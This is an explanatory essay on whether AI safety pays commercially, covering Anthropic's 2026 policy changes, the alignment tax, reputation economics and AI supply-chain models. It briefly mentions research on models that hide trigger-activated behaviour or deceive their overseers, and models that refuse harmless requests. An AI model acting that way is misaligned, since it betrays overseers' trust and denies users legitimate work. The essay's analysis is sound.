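# Whether AI safety and reliability pay commercially

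## What it means for safety to pay

Companies that build artificial intelligence spend money and time making it safe. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, train them to refuse harmful requests, watch for abuse and protect the finished systems from theft. Safety here means how far an AI system avoids causing harm, whether through its own behaviour or through people who misuse it. Reliability, which companies often sell alongside safety, means how consistently a system does its task correctly and stays available. Either one pays if customers, insurers and investors return what the company spent on it.

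A safeguard can easily be well worth the money for a model's deployer but lose money for its developer. A developer trains a model and sells access to it, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do. A deployer builds a model into its own products or operations, like a bank that uses one to read loan documents.

People in the industry disagree about whether safety pays, and statements from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, support both sides. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic wants "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same argument at an Amazon cloud conference in Washington, where CIO Dive quoted him as seeing no conflict between making models safe,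 secure and reliable and having the best one. On this view, safety wins over hesitant customers and prevents expensive accidents.

The opposing view is that safety is a cost that only careful firms bear. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". How firm the pledge was is disputed. The person who led the policy's rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments were always open to revision if other developers did not keep similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that they were binding. Also in February, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*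 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei had admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

Cynics think the talk of danger is itself the marketing. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, has some sympathy for this view because Anthropic called one model too dangerous for general release, then released a version with guardrails two months later. Thompson still thinks the caution may well have been justified. Safeguards usually cost much more than warnings, so evidence that warnings attract customers would be little help in judging whether safeguards pay for themselves.

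### Four things sold as safety

Much of the disagreement comes from the word. Sellers use "safety" for at least four different things, and the benefits go to different people.

Reliable output is the most obvious way for safety to pay. DoorDash, the food delivery company, built an automated contact centre on Claude in eight weeks. *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an undated Anthropic information sheet for business customers, partly credits Claude's ability to limit hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. DoorDash, as the buyer, gets most of the benefit. Correct answers reduce the complaints it receives and save its callers time.

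Safety also includes the security of data and systems. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a product that keeps the records of a customer's use of Claude in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the design. A bank that buys the product keeps custody of its confidential data, which benefits both the bank and its clients.

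The same product includes a good example of misuse prevention. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs that someone is using the model to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or has stolen a customer's login credentials. An alert about stolen credentials helps the customer, but stopping a cyberattack mostly benefits the intended victim, who may never have bought anything from Anthropic.

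The last is the reduction of catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a scale far beyond what the responsible firm could compensate. The abandoned pause pledge concerned this risk, as did warnings that Anthropic gave investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported the company's warnings that autonomous systems could do harm at scale without human intervention, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Nearly everyone benefits when this risk is reduced, but no customer can buy the protection only for itself, because people who pay nothing get it too.

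A company can therefore sell one kind of safety successfully while people who care about another kind denounce it. Banks were helping Anthropic design its data controls around the time its shares began trading. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful AI autonomously. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

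### The test

The capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a model safer is usually called the alignment tax. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the term first appeared in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Wiktionary limits the term to lost capability, while EA Forum's *Alignment tax* includes any additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The wider definition is more relevant commercially, since a month's delay costs money even if the model is just as capable. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes an extreme case, "Max Tax", in which aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the only choices are an unaligned system or none. Nobody seems to expect that extreme, and researchers can measure how far short of it particular methods fall.

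Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax: someone can be willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it. The commercial question is mostly about the first, specifically whether anyone reimburses a developer that pays the tax.

A safety measure pays when the extra sales, higher prices, market access, avoided losses and cheaper capital that it brings together exceed its direct cost plus the revenue lost to delay, refusals or weaker capability. Some of these terms need a gloss:

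- Market access means sales to buyers who could not, or would not, buy at all without the measure.
- Avoided losses are expected values: the size of a loss multiplied by how much the measure lowers its probability.
- Cheaper capital means that lenders charge less interest, or investors pay more for a share, because they think the company less likely to blow up.
- Refusals are requests that the model declines. Some of these are harmless requests from paying customers.

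The calculation includes both sales gained and sales lost, each net of the cost of serving the customer. It compares the company with the safety measure to the same company without it. A developer whose revenue doubled after it hired a safety team has learned very little about the team's effect, because revenue might have doubled anyway.

When people work out whether safety pays, they are most likely to leave out the cost of delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gives an unusually concrete example from Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective shareholders. Anthropic put off training a new base model for over a month while it strengthened its protections against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also told investors that safety measures may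 slow it against competitors and affect revenue growth. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch, including which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers, and what would happen to cash and pay. The 90-day figure is only a stress test, but a company can't know whether it can afford its safeguards without doing this kind of calculation.

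Harm to outsiders counts in this calculation only to the extent that a court, a regulator or an angry customer makes the company pay for it, yet preventing such harm is much of the purpose of safety. A safety measure can therefore fail to pay and still be the right thing to do, and a company may decide to bear the loss. Anthropic's legal structure allows for this. As a public benefit corporation, it must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, according to the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

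### An invented example

Suppose a developer is about to launch a model and considers adding a system that watches for misuse. Running the system costs $20 million a year. Building it delays the launch by three weeks, which costs $15 million. It also blocks some honest work, which costs another $5 million. It doesn't make the model less capable. The total cost is $40 million.

The monitoring also brings in $5 million of business from rivals' customers. Banks that could not use an unmonitored model now sign up, bringing in another $30 million. A serious misuse incident would cost the developer $250 million, and the monitoring cuts the yearly chance of one from 6% to 2%, which reduces the expected loss by $10 million. Lenders cut the interest rate on $5 billion of debt by 0.1 percentage points, which saves $5 million. These benefits total $50 million, which is more than the monitoring costs,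 so the measure pays.

If instead the monitoring worked only when the developer stored every customer's data for a month, and the banks' own rules didn't allow that, the developer would lose the $30 million.

| Yearly effect, $ million | Banks accept the monitoring | Banks do not |
|---|---|---|
| Customers won from rivals | +5 | +5 |
| Higher prices | 0 | 0 |
| Access to banks | +30 | 0 |
| Avoided losses | +10 | +10 |
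| Cheaper capital | +5 | +5 |
| Direct cost | −20 | −20 |
| Delay | −15 | −15 |
| Refusals | −5 | −5 |
| Weaker capability | 0 | 0 |
| **Net** | **+10** | **−20** |

The safeguard is equally good at catching misuse in both columns.

Anthropic faced a similar problem in 2026. Starting with its model Fable 5, it kept customers' data for 30 days, on the grounds that sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, and that nobody can connect the pieces once the data is gone. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the policy hard to accept. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that letting another company hold sensitive data meant they had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal storage rules. Two of the four kinds of safety were in conflict,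 because misuse prevention required Anthropic to hold data that the buyers' data security required it not to hold.

It is hard to tell how much this cost Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the data retention among the reasons why the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, along with several unpopular models, a strong competitor and a possible seasonal dip, and outsiders cannot separate their effects. Anthropic's response is better evidence that the problem was real. It worked with more than 100 customers on the design that leaves the data with them, and it does not charge for it, though a customer's cloud provider will bill for the storage. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 with no data retention at all. Anthropic's own argument about how attackers work implies that detection will be weaker in the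 meantime.

### Paying and standing apart

Safety can pay without giving a company an advantage over its rivals. Suppose the invented developer, in the version where the banks accept the monitoring, has two rivals in the same position. Each bank likes to buy from several vendors, so each developer that installs monitoring gets its $30 million. If all three install it, none gets the $5 million that the first one took from the others, because customers no longer have a reason to switch. Each developer still comes out $5 million ahead, but the monitoring no longer sets any of them apart.

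Safety can distinguish a developer from its competitors without paying commercially. For example, a developer that held back its best model for a year would stand out, but would very probably lose money.

The cost of delay also depends on what rivals do. Part of the loss is business that goes to whoever launches first, and that part disappears if everyone waits. An entire industry might therefore be able to afford a pause that would ruin a single company. This helps explain the remarks about competitors blazing ahead, and why the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus similarly. In his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but wants further steps to pace development to apply across the industry.

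Advertising safety may backfire in an industry where every seller has to be safe. According to Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, airlines found that raising fears about themselves was worse than keeping quiet. Safety can still be well worth the money to a carrier that never mentions it, because passengers would desert an airline they thought unsafe.

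### The case as a seller makes it

Anthropic's information sheet is a short example of the business case for safety that covers nearly all of it. It was written when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the company's current model, several generations ago. The central promise is that Anthropic's safety work means "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines", all of which are avoided losses. Anthropic also promises to remove barriers to adoption in critical parts of the customer's business, which lets the customer use AI where it otherwise couldn't.

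The evidence comes from three customers. A product manager at GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, found that Claude stood out for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors" and wrote consistent, accurate code. An executive at nCino, a banking software company, recalled that one of the first things they asked each provider about was its trust and security policy, and that Anthropic seemed ahead. At DoorDash, Claude's handling of hallucinations, abusive language and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads) helped cut development time by 50%.

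These are reasonable things to want, and the nCino comment is modest evidence that safety policy can affect a purchase. But nCino is one customer, chosen by the seller, and the same executive also praised the model's performance, so we can't tell which of the two decided the purchase. We also aren't told what DoorDash was comparing against when it reported the 50%. Anthropic puts no dollar figure on any crisis, outage or fine avoided, and it leaves out possible drawbacks such as refusals, delays and price.

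These figures are also missing outside Anthropic. PwC's *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI* acknowledges that little data exists on how often AI incidents happen or what they cost. PwC is a consultancy with an interest in selling responsible AI measures. In its 2024 survey of US executives, the top reason for not having such measures was the inability to quantify their effects.

The sheet also mixes the four kinds of safety. Much of it is about research into grave dangers, such as models that behave normally until a hidden trigger sets them off, or models that learn to deceive the people overseeing them. Anthropic presents its Responsible Scaling Policy, which then contained the pause pledge, as a reason to buy. But the customers describe getting accurate code, a security policy and a contact centre that was set up quickly, and none of them mentions a pause.

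## Economic theory of quality that buyers cannot see

None of those customers could have checked the pause pledge, even if they cared about it. A software company can count the bugs in the code Claude writes, but it has almost no way to tell whether Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model. Economists have studied markets with this problem since 1970, starting with used cars. Their results help predict which kinds of safety a market will pay for.

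### What buyers can check, and when

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality, a scheme that *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces to Phillip Nelson's work of 1970. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before paying, but can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is a common example, because a driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that customers still worry about this after paying the bill.

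Reliability is mostly an experience good. It is also partly a search good, because a buyer such as a bank can test a model on its own loan documents before signing a contract. But buyers learn how reliable a model is only if someone checks its answers. A lawyer who looks up every case a model cites will soon know how often it invents one, but may never find out otherwise. Where checking an answer takes as long as doing the work, reliability also becomes a credence good.

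Data security is harder to see. A customer can read the contract and inspect the design but may never learn that someone copied its records. Sellers can sometimes make security easier to verify. When Anthropic let customers keep their own logs under their own encryption keys, the customers' engineers could verify custody of the logs instead of relying on a promise.

Misuse prevention is a credence good for nearly every buyer, because a customer sees only its own account and cannot tell how many attackers the developer stopped elsewhere. Reducing catastrophic risk is an extreme case. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. The careless developer would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the careful one a 99% chance, so a customer who watched both for a decade would probably learn almost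 nothing about which one was careful.

Customers notice the drawbacks of safety straight away, such as a higher price, a late launch or a refused request. When they compare two models, they can see many of these drawbacks but little of what the safeguards achieve.

### Akerlof's lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explained how hidden quality can ruin a market even if everyone in it behaves sensibly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded him a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, judged the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

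The argument starts with used cars. Owners know whether their car is a lemon, American slang for a bad one, but buyers don't. Since buyers can't tell the cars apart, good and bad ones sell at the same price, and buyers will pay only what an average car is worth to them. Owners of the best cars think this is too little and keep their cars. The average car on sale is now worse, so buyers offer less, and owners of fairly good cars drop out as well.

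Akerlof gave an example in which the better cars keep leaving the market until none are left. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so with full information every car would be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, so buyers who can't tell the cars apart value them at 0.75p. This is always less than the price, so nobody trades.

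Suppose a careful AI vendor spends $10 on each unit of service and a careless one spends $6. Buyers would value careful service at $12 and careless service at $7 if they could tell them apart. If half the vendors are careful, a buyer expects $9.50 of value and won't pay $10, so the careful vendors lose money and leave.

AI vendors can also be tempted to lower quality, because they decide how careful to be, whereas Akerlof's car owners sell cars whose quality is already fixed. Suppose 80% of vendors were careful, so that buyers would pay up to $11. Each careful vendor could still make an extra $4 per unit by secretly skimping. Buyers who understand this will offer no more than $7, and they will get careless service.

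The market for AI has not collapsed, because buyers can see most of what they are buying. It seems more plausible that vendors will compete hard on ability, speed and price, but earn nothing from precautions that nobody can see. Whether that happens depends mainly on what customers find out later.

### The price of honesty

A seller that wants repeat business has a reason not to cheat. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this reason is strong enough to prevent cheating. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. But they also assumed that if a seller cheats anyone, every customer learns of it by the next period and stops buying from that seller.

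Sellers can have reason to cheat even if every customer would find out. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of honest production, an honest seller makes no profit, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it will cheat. Customers have to pay more than that cost so that the seller has future profits to lose. Klein and Leffler compared this extra payment to "protection money".

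Their general proof allows for many cost curves and lets a cheat expand its output, but with constant unit costs the result takes only a few lines. Let H be the unit cost of high quality, L the unit cost of low quality, p the price and r the interest rate per period. A seller that skimps for one period saves H − L on each unit. From the next period on, it loses a profit of p − H per period forever. At interest rate r, that endless income is worth (p − H)/r today. Honesty pays if the loss is at least as big as the saving:

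(p − H)/r ≥ H − L, which is the same as p ≥ H + r(H − L).

The margin r(H − L) is the quality premium, the smallest margin above cost that makes honest quality more profitable than secret skimping.

Now suppose that customers discover skimping in any one period only with probability d. The expected loss falls to d(p − H)/r, and the condition becomes

p ≥ H + (r/d)(H − L).

This price also deters a seller that plans to skimp on quality every period until somebody notices. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, Shapiro (1980) derived an equivalent formula and gave safety features as an example of something that is hard to detect even after purchase.

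The lowest honest price rises quickly as discovery becomes less likely, given the costs from the example above (H = 10 and L = 6) and an interest rate of 10% per period.

| Chance of discovery per period (d) | Average wait for discovery, in periods | Quality premium | Lowest honest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 40 | 50 |

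The precaution costs only 4 in every row. Customers need to pay 4% more than cost at d = 1, but five times the cost at d = 0.01.

Most buyers would stop buying careful service long before that. The buyer in the example values careful service at 12 and careless service at 7, and can get the careless kind for 6, a gain of 1. It will choose careful service only if the price is 11 or less, which requires d to be at least 0.4. When discovery is less likely than that, nobody would buy careful service, even though it would still be worth more than it costs to produce. Klein and Leffler acknowledged that the premium needed to guarantee quality may exceed what the extra quality is worth to customers.

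The chance of discovery per period, d, is probably very different for different kinds of safety. If a model keeps making up clauses in loan agreements, a bank that checks its files will notice within weeks. But if a developer quietly halved its testing for biological-weapons abilities, the cut might go undetected for decades, or until a disaster. More frequent purchases don't necessarily help, because the ratio r/d is what matters. A shorter period lowers r, the interest per period, but it also lowers d unless each use gives the customer a new opportunity to notice the problem.

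A careful seller can survive much more easily when customers discover quality late than when they will probably never discover it. Shapiro also considered quality that customers are certain to discover, but only after a lag. With the same costs, a lag of five periods raises the honest price to about 12.4.

### Why large developers may do better than the table suggests

In the formula, safety is a cost per unit, but much of a developer's safety spending, such as testing before a launch, doesn't depend on how many customers it has. If secretly skimping would save the developer a fixed amount S each year, honesty pays as long as the total yearly profit it would lose if discovered is at least (r/d)S.

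The hypothetical developer in the previous section spends $20 million a year on monitoring for misuse. With r = 0.1 and d = 0.05, it needs $40 million a year of profit at risk. A large developer could easily earn that much from customers who chose it for its model's abilities without considering monitoring. Profits from capability can therefore keep a developer honest about safety, but only if customers would leave and stay away once they found out it had neglected safety.

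Klein and Leffler also found that a firm needs a smaller premium if customers expect demand for its product to grow, because it has more future sales to lose. This should help in an industry growing as fast as AI. However, they found that a seller will cheat from the start if everyone knows when it will shut down. It will cheat in its last period, so buyers will pay only for minimum quality then. The seller therefore has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Uncertainty about the shutdown date can prevent this, because the seller might always have more business to come. Still, a developer that expects either to win the AI race or to go bankrupt within two years has much less reason to protect its reputation than one that expects to sell models for decades.

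### How a new seller earns a reputation

In Shapiro's model, a new seller has no reputation to lose, so buyers won't pay it a premium. It has to accept the price of minimum quality until it has proved itself, even if it produces high quality from the start. With the numbers above, and if buyers are certain to discover its quality after one period, it first loses 4 on each unit, which costs 10 to make and sells for 6. After that it can charge 10.4 and earn 0.4 a period, which is 10% interest on the 4 it gave up. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, the published version of the paper, Shapiro (1983) therefore argues that the premium both deters sellers from cutting quality and repays them for building a reputation.

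An established seller's premium is therefore a return on its early losses, though it may look like excess profit. Those losses get much larger when quality is hard to see. If customers have only a 0.05 probability per period of recognizing a careful newcomer, the newcomer sells at a loss for 20 periods on average before it can charge 18. Few investors would wait that long for a seller to earn a reputation for safety that buyers cannot easily see.

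Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, argued that reputation can only work imperfectly because it rewards quality with a lag. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, reached a somewhat more favorable result for products whose quality customers can't judge accurately even after using them. In that model, high-quality sellers still end up with more customers, because fewer customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. This mechanism could well reward developers for reducing hallucinations, since even customers who check only some of the answers will complain more about the worse model. It can't do much to reward precautions against rare disasters, because until a disaster happens, customers are as satisfied with a developer that skips the precautions as with one that takes them.

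A minimum standard lowers the price needed to keep sellers honest. If the law forbids anything that costs less than 8 to produce, a seller with H = 10 saves only 2 per unit by cheating, instead of 4. At d = 0.05, the honest price falls from 18 to 14. As Shapiro pointed out, however, customers who wanted the cheap version can no longer buy it. The calculation assumes that inspectors can enforce the minimum.

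### Signals, warranties and certificates

A careful seller can try to prove its quality before customers discover it for themselves. One way is to signal it by doing something that a careless seller would not find worthwhile. *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991) shows how a high price can be such a signal. At a price of 13, for example, a careful seller makes 3 on each sale and a careless one makes 7, so the careless seller loses more from each customer the high price drives away. As more buyers learn the product's quality, the careful seller has less need to signal it and can lower its price.

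Klein and Leffler gave a similar explanation for advertising and for expensive shop fittings, such as a carpet cut to fit one store. The store can't recover the money if its customers leave, so it has a reason to keep quality high. By this reasoning, a data centre is a fairly weak guarantee of quality, because its owner can rent it out to someone else, and money spent on a brand is a stronger one.

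A signal can't show buyers which sellers are careful if careless sellers can copy it at no greater cost. A safety policy, for example, costs about the same to write whether or not the company intends to follow it. Even an expensive signal fails if buyers never learn which sellers were careless, because a careless seller then keeps its customers and recovers the expense as a careful one does.

A warranty commits the seller to pay if the product fails, so it costs a careless seller more, because its product fails more often. Suppose careful service fails 1% of the time, careless service fails 5% of the time, and skimping saves the seller 4 per unit. Skimping raises the chance of a payout by four percentage points, so the payout must be at least 100 to deter it, or ten times what the service costs to produce. If customers can prove only half of the failures, the payout must be at least 200.

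A warranty is useless if nobody can prove the failure or trace it to the seller, or if the seller can't afford to pay. Because sellers can pay only so much, any warranty is limited in what it can do about catastrophes. Customers may also take less care once they have a guarantee. This is a problem with AI, because the customer who deploys a model writes its instructions and decides what it may do. Shapiro left warranties out of his economic model partly for such reasons. He gave the example of a washing machine that its owner expects to last ten years but that is guaranteed for only one, so the seller can still skimp on how well it works after the first year.

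Third-party certification makes a credence good more like a search good. An expert inspects what the buyer can't, and the buyer checks for the certificate before buying. Certification fails if the expert can't measure the property either, or if the developer changes the model after the inspection.

Certification also fails if the certifier skimps. Buyers can't see the quality of an audit any better than the quality of a model, so the reputation condition applies to auditors too. Suppose a thorough audit costs $500,000 and a superficial one $100,000. With r = 0.1 and d = 0.05, an auditor with a single client needs a fee of $1.3 million to stay honest. An auditor with many clients can charge each of them less, because it could lose them all after one exposed failure. However, if developers pay for their own audits and can choose the most lenient auditor, a strict auditor may lose more business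 than a lax one.

### What deployers and developers would each invest

So far the seller has been a single firm, but a product's safety usually depends on both the developer and the deployer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain with one developer and several competing deployers. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot might give unqualified legal advice to a customer who asks about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation.

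The companies act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Everyone maximizes profit and anticipates the later steps. A deployer's cost per unit of output, before fees, is

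c = a + b/N^β, where N = k + (n + 1)^ρ.

Here n is the number of training examples that the developer collects for safety, and k is the number that the deployer adds. Even a perfectly trained model would leave production and accident costs of a. The rest is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent. It starts at b and shrinks as N grows, faster if β is larger. With β = 0.5, four times as much data halves it. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data fit each deployer's task less well than the deployer's own data. If ρ = 0.5, about 10,000 of the developer's examples do as much for a deployer as 100 of its own, but the developer's examples help every deployer.

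Tsoy found that competing deployers generally aim for more safety than would maximize the profits of the industry as a whole. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. This benefits the deployer, but it only moves customers around within the industry. For five deployers with quite similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each deployer aims for about 1.9 times as much safety training as the industry would choose if it acted as one company.

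That doesn't mean the products are too safe. In the same example, the deployers' target is only about 9% above the level that is best for companies and customers together, and that comparison includes customers' gains from cheaper products but not any harm they suffer in accidents. More competition doesn't always improve safety. It also makes deployers less profitable, and having more rivals lowers the amount of safety training that each deployer aims for.

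The developer's customers pay for safety only through the fee, which is negotiated after the developer has spent the money on safety training. Tsoy uses a standard account of bargaining in which each pair of companies splits the gain from its deal according to bargaining power, taking all other deals as given. A developer with half of the bargaining power gets half of the gain from its safety training but pays all of the cost, so it may stop too early. The deployers together would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay on behalf of the others.

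With flat subscription fees, equal bargaining power and ρ = 0.5, the formulas imply that the developer collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximize industry profit, provided that deployers would add some of their own at either level. With fees per token (the small chunks of text by which developers usually measure use), it collects even less, about an eighth in the example with five deployers.

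When the developer underinvests, the final products aren't necessarily less safe. As long as deployers are adding their own data, they make up for whatever the developer leaves out, and the total stays the same. But this is wasteful, because each deployer pays separately for work that the developer could have done once for all of them. The products become less safe if the developer underinvests when deployers are adding no data.

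Making the developer liable may have little effect on investment. Tsoy finds that if a regulator only moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer raises its fees to cover it and everyone invests the same as before. Competition among developers lowers the fees but doesn't change investment either.

These results are fairly encouraging for reliability and everyday safety, but they depend on deployers paying for the accidents. If nobody connects a kind of accident with the deployer, b is close to zero for it, and so is investment in preventing it. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful, which excludes over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests. The model covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data. It explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so it doesn't show whether profit would lead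 anyone to prevent a catastrophe.

### How a weak rule can backfire

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied a simpler supply chain, with one developer and one deployer. They concluded that a weak safety rule applying only to the deployer can make the product less safe than no rule.

In the basic version of the model, the two companies agree how to divide the revenue before either invests. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety, and the deployer can raise it further. Revenue equals the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so large improvements cost disproportionately more. If they divide the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

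Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current level of 0.5. The developer can now do no safety work and leave it all to the deployer, which adds the full 0.49 because it would otherwise have no product to sell. Safety falls to 0.49, the deployer's profit falls to about 0.005, and the developer's profit rises to 0.245.

This trick works only because the rule guarantees that the deployer will make up the shortfall. Without the rule, if the developer did nothing, the deployer would add only its usual 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this basic version with quadratic costs, for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

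Rules that bind both companies work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the deployer must then reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have preferred this outcome, but without the rules neither could trust the other to invest so much. The law lets each rely on the other's investment, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

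In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for deployers doesn't backfire in this way. It either changes nothing or raises safety, though a very strict one can make AI unprofitable to use. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of direct modelling of competition and bargaining. The timing of the negotiations probably matters too. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so it has less to offer if it does less. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the developer has already secured its share of the revenue, so it can leave the work to the deployer without reducing that share. If so, which model is closer to reality depends on whether deployers sign long contracts before they know how safe the AI will be, or can renegotiate once they have seen it.

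### Careful incumbents and careless newcomers

Large developers may also lose business because they have a reputation to protect. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) compares an established company with a newcomer. The public and regulators watch the established company more closely, so it has to meet a stricter safety standard to avoid a scandal.

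Each company trains its model on examples and chooses what share of them teach the most useful answer and what share teach the safest one. These answers sometimes differ, so the established company has to give up some usefulness, which more data cannot restore. The newcomer can use a larger share of its data to teach usefulness, or all of it if nobody checks its model's safety. It could therefore match the established company's performance with a finite amount of data, even if the established company had an infinite amount.

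With less extreme numbers, the newcomer still has an advantage once the established company's dataset is large enough. Using an estimate of how language models improve with data, Jagadeesan and colleagues found a middle range in which the amount of data the newcomer needs grows as the 0.75 power of the size of the established company's dataset. In that range, if the established company's dataset grows 16-fold, the newcomer's has to grow only 8-fold to keep up. Beyond that range, the amount the newcomer needs stops growing.

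The result helps competition but harms safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom for safety" as small companies take advantage of the weaker scrutiny. But they assume that customers choose the model that performs best, so their analysis leaves out customers who would pay for safety. They also don't ask whether the newcomer survives in the long run, when its growth would presumably attract the same scrutiny.

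The less safety and usefulness conflict, the smaller the newcomer's advantage. The newcomer needs more data when the safest answer is more often the most useful one, and if the two always coincided, it would gain nothing from being careless. Research that lowers the alignment tax would therefore protect careful companies from careless competitors, even if no customer could see the difference in safety.

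## Whether safety sold in cars, aviation and cloud computing

If the theory is right, customers should reward safety they can see and mostly ignore the rest. We can test this against decades of evidence from cars, airlines and business software, much of it from companies that hurt people or lost their customers' data.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

In September 1955 Ford launched its 1956 cars with an advertising campaign about safety, which no carmaker had used as a major selling point before. Robert McNamara, the vice-president behind it, seems to have believed in the cause. He also had little else to advertise, because General Motors (GM) had restyled its Chevrolets and Ford had hardly changed its cars. Every new Ford had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way slowly in a crash. Seat belts and dashboard padding cost $25 extra. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to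 almost $22 million, and set aside a third of it for safety advertisements.

GM began to pull ahead of Ford in late December. In January Ford's management told its publicity staff to play down safety, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. Many people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". The Henry Ford museum's page on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, also says the campaign did not increase sales.

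*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US road safety agency, argues that safety sold well. Ford's sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Ford reported that 45% of buyers ordered the padding and about 14% ordered belts, though another count puts belts at 11%. By comparison, only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. McNamara told Congress that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month.

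These figures are good evidence that the campaign didn't ruin Ford's year, but they don't show that it paid. Ford supplied the belts and padding at cost, so it made no direct profit on them. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold 200,000 extra cars, about an eighth of the year's total, but they could only compare sales with their own pessimistic forecast. In 1957, when Ford was advertising style and power again, its market share rose to 30.4%.

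Even a successful campaign might not have set Ford apart for long, because GM was offering seat belts as an option by late autumn 1955, after earlier refusing to. According to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, GM executives also pressed Ford to drop the campaign because they thought talk of crashes would put people off cars altogether.

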